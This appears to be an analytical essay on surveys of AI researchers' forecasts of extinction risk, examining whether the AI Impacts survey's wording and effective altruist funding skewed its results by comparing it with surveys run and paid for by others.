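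Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and he would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace mostly agrees. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she writes that the forecasts are rough estimates and that doing more dedicated analysis is often better than acting on the exact numbers. She still thinks the forecasts are worth collecting, because people have often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction.

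Another weakness, which Grace herself acknowledges, is that the extinction questions also covered disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Her team included disempowerment to cover futures in which humanity is effectively finished but some people are still alive. Grace suspects that the fraction for literal extinction is low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She grants that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

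Her own team also mentions only extinction in the title of the journal paper's section on these answers, "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", so it is hard to blame journalists for doing the same. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would solve the problem and would take only one extra question.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Some people may write 5% when they mean a much smaller chance that they have no feel for. In an experiment reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first listed the odds of other events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

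Grace and colleagues list this result among their paper's caveats and accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that it matters much. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or far more, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere while the 5% answers were all confused attempts at a tiny number. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that the lower numbers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

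Her last point is stronger than she suggests. Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the format at the same time, and one of the examples was the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The median of 1 in 30 million may only mean that people picked a number near the lowest probability they were shown. The experiment is good evidence that the public has no stable estimate, but it gives little reason to think that people really believe the lower figure.

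Grace's argument about whole numbers is less convincing. Many people think in multiples of five, especially when they have to make five numbers add up to 100%. For them, 5% is the smallest number they would use to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Some of the respondents who gave the median answer of 5% may have meant only that. This wouldn't affect the 38% to 51% of respondents who gave at least 10%, so that range is safer to quote than the median.

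Grace also argues that if the effect were real and lasting, people who think harder about AI would come across other small risks and lower their estimates. Instead, respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had given it little. But as the preprint notes about a similar comparison, people may think a lot about a danger because it already worries them. The ESPAI team could learn more by giving the "1-in-X" version to a few hundred randomly chosen researchers.

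### Do the questions lean toward the funders' concerns?

The survey's wording may steer respondents toward concern about AI. The impact question gives human extinction as an example of the worst outcome. It also gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of the best, so the scale itself is balanced, but most respondents then get a further question about extinction and no matching one about flourishing. Some also read a long passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous, which invokes King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, and then rate how important the problem is. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. The passage and rating questions, which AI Impacts prints in full, include no argument from the other side. People who had just read a good rebuttal might have answered differently.

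These choices reflect what worries the team and its funders. The team tested whether one of them affected the results. Its question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research had always included work on "long-term existential risks" among its examples. In 2023 the team added an example about bias in AI for half of the respondents, which is closer to what many critics of EA care about. The difference between the two groups' answers was tiny and well within what chance could produce.

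There is also evidence against a lean in the list of dangers that half of the respondents rated before the team had mentioned extinction. The list has eleven scenarios, and respondents said how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The shares choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern were highest for these five:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
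| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control people | 73% |
| AI worsening economic inequality | 71% |

The two scenarios closest to the funders' fears ranked lower. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing the human role in decisions ranked tenth. A team trying to promote those fears would have had little reason to add this list. But the ranking doesn't show that researchers think such catastrophes are unlikely, because the ratings can reflect how probable a danger is, how severe it is, or both.

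The team has also published all the question wordings and the results that make its forecasts look unreliable. Its reporting of the late FAOL date has been good but not perfect. When AI Impacts first posted the 2022 results, it gave only the HLMI forecast, because nobody had yet analyzed the FAOL answers. The page warned that the HLMI date was probably too early as an overall estimate. For 2023, the paper's abstract gives both dates, and AI Impacts mentioned the gap between them in the first item of its announcement.

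Other writers have been more selective. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those seven gave only the earlier of the two dates.

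## Checking against surveys run and paid for by others

If effective altruist funding had raised the ESPAI's numbers, surveys with other backers should get lower numbers when they use the same question. Hardly any of those surveys have used it. Two other teams used nearly the same question about good and bad outcomes, but both had ties to effective altruism. The surveys that were clearly independent of effective altruism asked about something else.

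### Who was behind the other surveys

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) name no funder for the survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. But both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they thank Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, for help with the questions. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, several of the team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre was then part of the same Oxford institute, whose major funders included Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy has also supported the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers ran the 2022 forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues reported on. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) credits the ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge program for research on AI safety.

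Two surveys have no link to effective altruism. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) lists only British public research money and support from the team's own university, University College London. The other is a 2016 poll of senior AI researchers by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. A 2022 survey of computational linguists by Julian Michael and colleagues is harder to classify. Most of the team worked at New York University, but one senior member, Samuel Bowman, has since moved to Anthropic to work on AI safety.

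| Survey | Backing | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Future of Humanity Institute | 170 | 31% | Probability that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Mean 18% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Allen Institute for AI | 80 | 41% | When superintelligence will arrive | 92.5% said in more than 25 years or never |
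| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 524 | 17% | Probability that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | New York University | 327 | 5% | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | 162 | – | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
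| ESPAI, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2,778 | 15% | Probability that HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | UK public funding | 4,260 | 4–8% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | ERA Fellowship | 111 | 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

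### The closest matches

Zhang's survey is the best comparison. Her team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, as the ESPAI did in 2016 and 2022, and offered them the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that her survey's median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The ESPAI's median was 5% both three years earlier and three years later, so a steady trend in opinion can't explain the difference.

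The lowest median on this question therefore came from a team that shared a major funder with AI Impacts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funding leads to alarming answers. Wording may explain some of the gap. AI Impacts cautions that Zhang's team changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of the data isn't directly comparable. Differences in who responded are a less likely explanation. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on the same survey, Zhang's team found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of publications and citations) than non-respondents, but highly cited researchers were also less likely to answer the ESPAI.

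Müller and Bostrom's 18% looks like evidence the other way, until one sees where it came from. They surveyed four groups:

| Group | Respondents | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
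| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |

About two thirds of the answers came from the first two groups, whose members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted. The other two groups mostly did technical work, and Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of their members had never heard of them. These two groups' means of 6% and 8% are close to the ESPAI's 9% in 2023. The team, questionnaire and backing were the same for all four groups, yet the highest mean was four times the lowest, so the choice of whom to ask evidently made a large difference.

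Some skeptics did not answer this survey either. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen nonrespondents to reply and got three more answers, too few to show what the other nonrespondents thought.

The tournament produced the lowest figures. Its AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. This doesn't really conflict with the ESPAI, because the question covered only extinction and had a deadline, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.5% to 10%. The superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, about a thirteenth of the ESPAI's median. They are not AI researchers, so their answer is much more relevant to whether the researchers are right than to whether AI Impacts measured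 the researchers' opinions fairly. The low number is still relevant to the funding charge, because an institute supported by Open Philanthropy published it.

These results are evidence against the idea that EA money reliably leads to higher estimates. They are less informative about the subtler worry that funders pick researchers who already share their concerns, because those researchers could honestly report low numbers and still have chosen the subject.

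### What the outsiders asked

Etzioni's poll was an early attempt to rebut Bostrom. In 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent Etzioni's question to its 193 fellows, an elected group of senior researchers, and 80 replied. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. About two thirds said in more than 25 years, a quarter said never, and nobody said within ten years. MIT Technology Review published his article about the poll under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

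Etzioni hadn't asked his respondents whether superintelligence was a threat, and something can be both distant and dangerous. His results don't contradict Müller and Bostrom's either. The median respondent in their survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, 27 years after the survey ended, and only a 10% chance of leading to superintelligence within two years after that. Many of those people would presumably also have chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni had no EA funding and still overstated his findings, in the opposite direction from Harris.

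Michael's team came closer to the ESPAI's subject by asking whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of their respondents, 36% agreed. That is near the 38% to 51% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad, but nobody knows what probability Michael's respondents took "plausible" to mean. A nuclear war is also less severe than extinction, so they may have been somewhat less worried than the ESPAI's respondents. Only about one in twenty researchers in the target population took part.

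Some computer scientists were worried about AI long before effective altruism existed. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it overwhelming. The poll was small and vaguely worded, but EA donors could not have influenced it.

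### The UCL survey

The most important alternative to the ESPAI is the UCL survey, which is larger and has no EA funding. In its best-known result, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They identified 165,226 authors and, in June 2024, emailed a random selection of 99,516. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. Their population is broader than the ESPAI's because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Still, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

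The 3% is a share of the 3,718 people who answered the open question. One researcher first sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then settled on 51 categories, and each answer could fall into up to three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

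The ranking depends heavily on how the coders divided the answers into 51 categories. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories, and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. "Alignment and control" made up 4.0% of answers, and other categories were "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), which the ESPAI's extinction questions also cover. Together with existential risk, these categories cover a small minority of answers, at most 12% and probably fewer because some answers had several codes. The combined group would rank above malicious use only if the misuse categories stayed separate, and four of those together cover nearly 25%.

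In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that the UCL survey's methods were worse than her own in most relevant ways. She says that its response rate was 4%, against 15% for the 2023 ESPAI, and that the team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She was writing about the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

Grace's 4% response rate for the UCL survey is the number of surveys the team analyzed divided by the number of invitations. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which includes everyone who started. Grace's 15% for her own survey, the ESPAI, includes everyone who answered any question, so she compares the strictest count for UCL with a generous one for the ESPAI. The completion rates are 5.3% for the UCL survey and 14% for the ESPAI. The ESPAI's rate is still much higher, as one would expect from a survey that paid participants $50.

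By 2024 the ESPAI had probably lost most of this advantage. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of that year's round. Invitations numbered in the tens of thousands, and even with only 20,000, 1,580 responses would be a response rate below 8%. AI Impacts also mistakenly describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round was larger.

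Grace is right about the exclusions. The UCL team dropped 1,058 of 5,318 completed surveys. It says it kept only those from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which is a proper reason with no obvious connection to opinions about AI. Oddly, though, many people finished the survey without consenting to it, and the team doesn't explain why. Grace also complains that the choice of whom to survey wasn't transparent, but the 2026 paper describes it clearly enough for another team to repeat. Her strongest criticism is that the UCL team reports no attempt to measure nonresponse bias. About 95% of the people invited never finished the survey, and the team says only that some self-selection is likely.

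### How 3% and 5% can both be true

Even a perfect UCL survey wouldn't contradict the ESPAI's 5% median, because the UCL team asked people for their greatest worry, while the ESPAI team asked how likely an outcome was. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance at some unknown date and still name deepfakes as the greatest worry because they see them every week.

The ESPAI found this pattern among its respondents, who were most often concerned about false information despite their 5% median. When the UCL team gave respondents a list of harms, disinformation was also among the top three. The general mood was similar too. In the UCL survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% said the risks are greater, and most ESPAI respondents were also optimists. So the two surveys got similar answers to similar questions, even though they had different funders.

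The UCL result does make it harder to portray researchers as frightened. More than a third of ESPAI respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. Anyone who firmly believed that would have good reason to make it their top worry, yet at most 12% of UCL respondents named anything close to it. Perhaps many researchers think the danger is too far off to worry about now. Or they may not be very sure of their numbers, which would fit how their forecasts of dates change with a question's wording.

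In their introduction, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL criticize the field of AI safety for putting speculative long-term risks ahead of immediate ones, and say that asking for probabilities of extinction sheds "very little light" on researchers' uncertainty. Their funding came through a program on responsible AI, for a project meant to give the public more say. Someone who rejects the ESPAI because people worried about AI ran it should be equally suspicious of the UCL survey, whose team doubted existential risk, sorted the answers by hand and found little mention of it, though neither team's views prove that its results are biased.

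The data also don't fully support the conclusion that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the team did not define the term.

In Field's small survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field found two clusters of belief. One group thinks of AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other as an agent that may come to resist control.

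Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and it may exist because people worried about AI risk read more about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that paid for the work. Critics of the ESPAI should object to this kind of recruitment.

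### Why the comparison can't settle the matter

No two of these surveys differ only in who paid for them. Zhang's team and the ESPAI drew respondents from the same conferences, but in different years and with differently worded questions. The UCL survey and the ESPAI differ in nearly every respect.

Even the shared term "high-level machine intelligence" is misleading, because the surveys define it differently. Müller and Bostrom define it as machine intelligence that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, while the ESPAI requires it to outperform people at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly quotes the older definition as the ESPAI's.

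Opinions may also have changed since the main surveys. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The surveys used different questions and samples, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from changed opinions.

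The choice of subject also matters. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were about that subject, and it might well have come up less often if the interviewers had just asked the researchers what worried them.

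Funding may most affect which questions researchers ask. People who fear an AI catastrophe will pay to find out how likely researchers think it is, while people who consider the question misguided, like the UCL team, leave it out of their surveys. As a result, neither of the two surveys clearly outside EA produced a probability to compare with the ESPAI's 5%.

To fill this gap, AI Impacts and a publicly funded team could each survey a random half of the field next time, using the same questionnaire and the same payment. Any clear difference in the answers would then come from the sender. Splitting the field is practical, since AI Impacts already shared its pool of authors with another survey in 2022. To find out whether a team's beliefs affect the questions it writes, each team could also draft its own questionnaire, and both teams could send out both versions.
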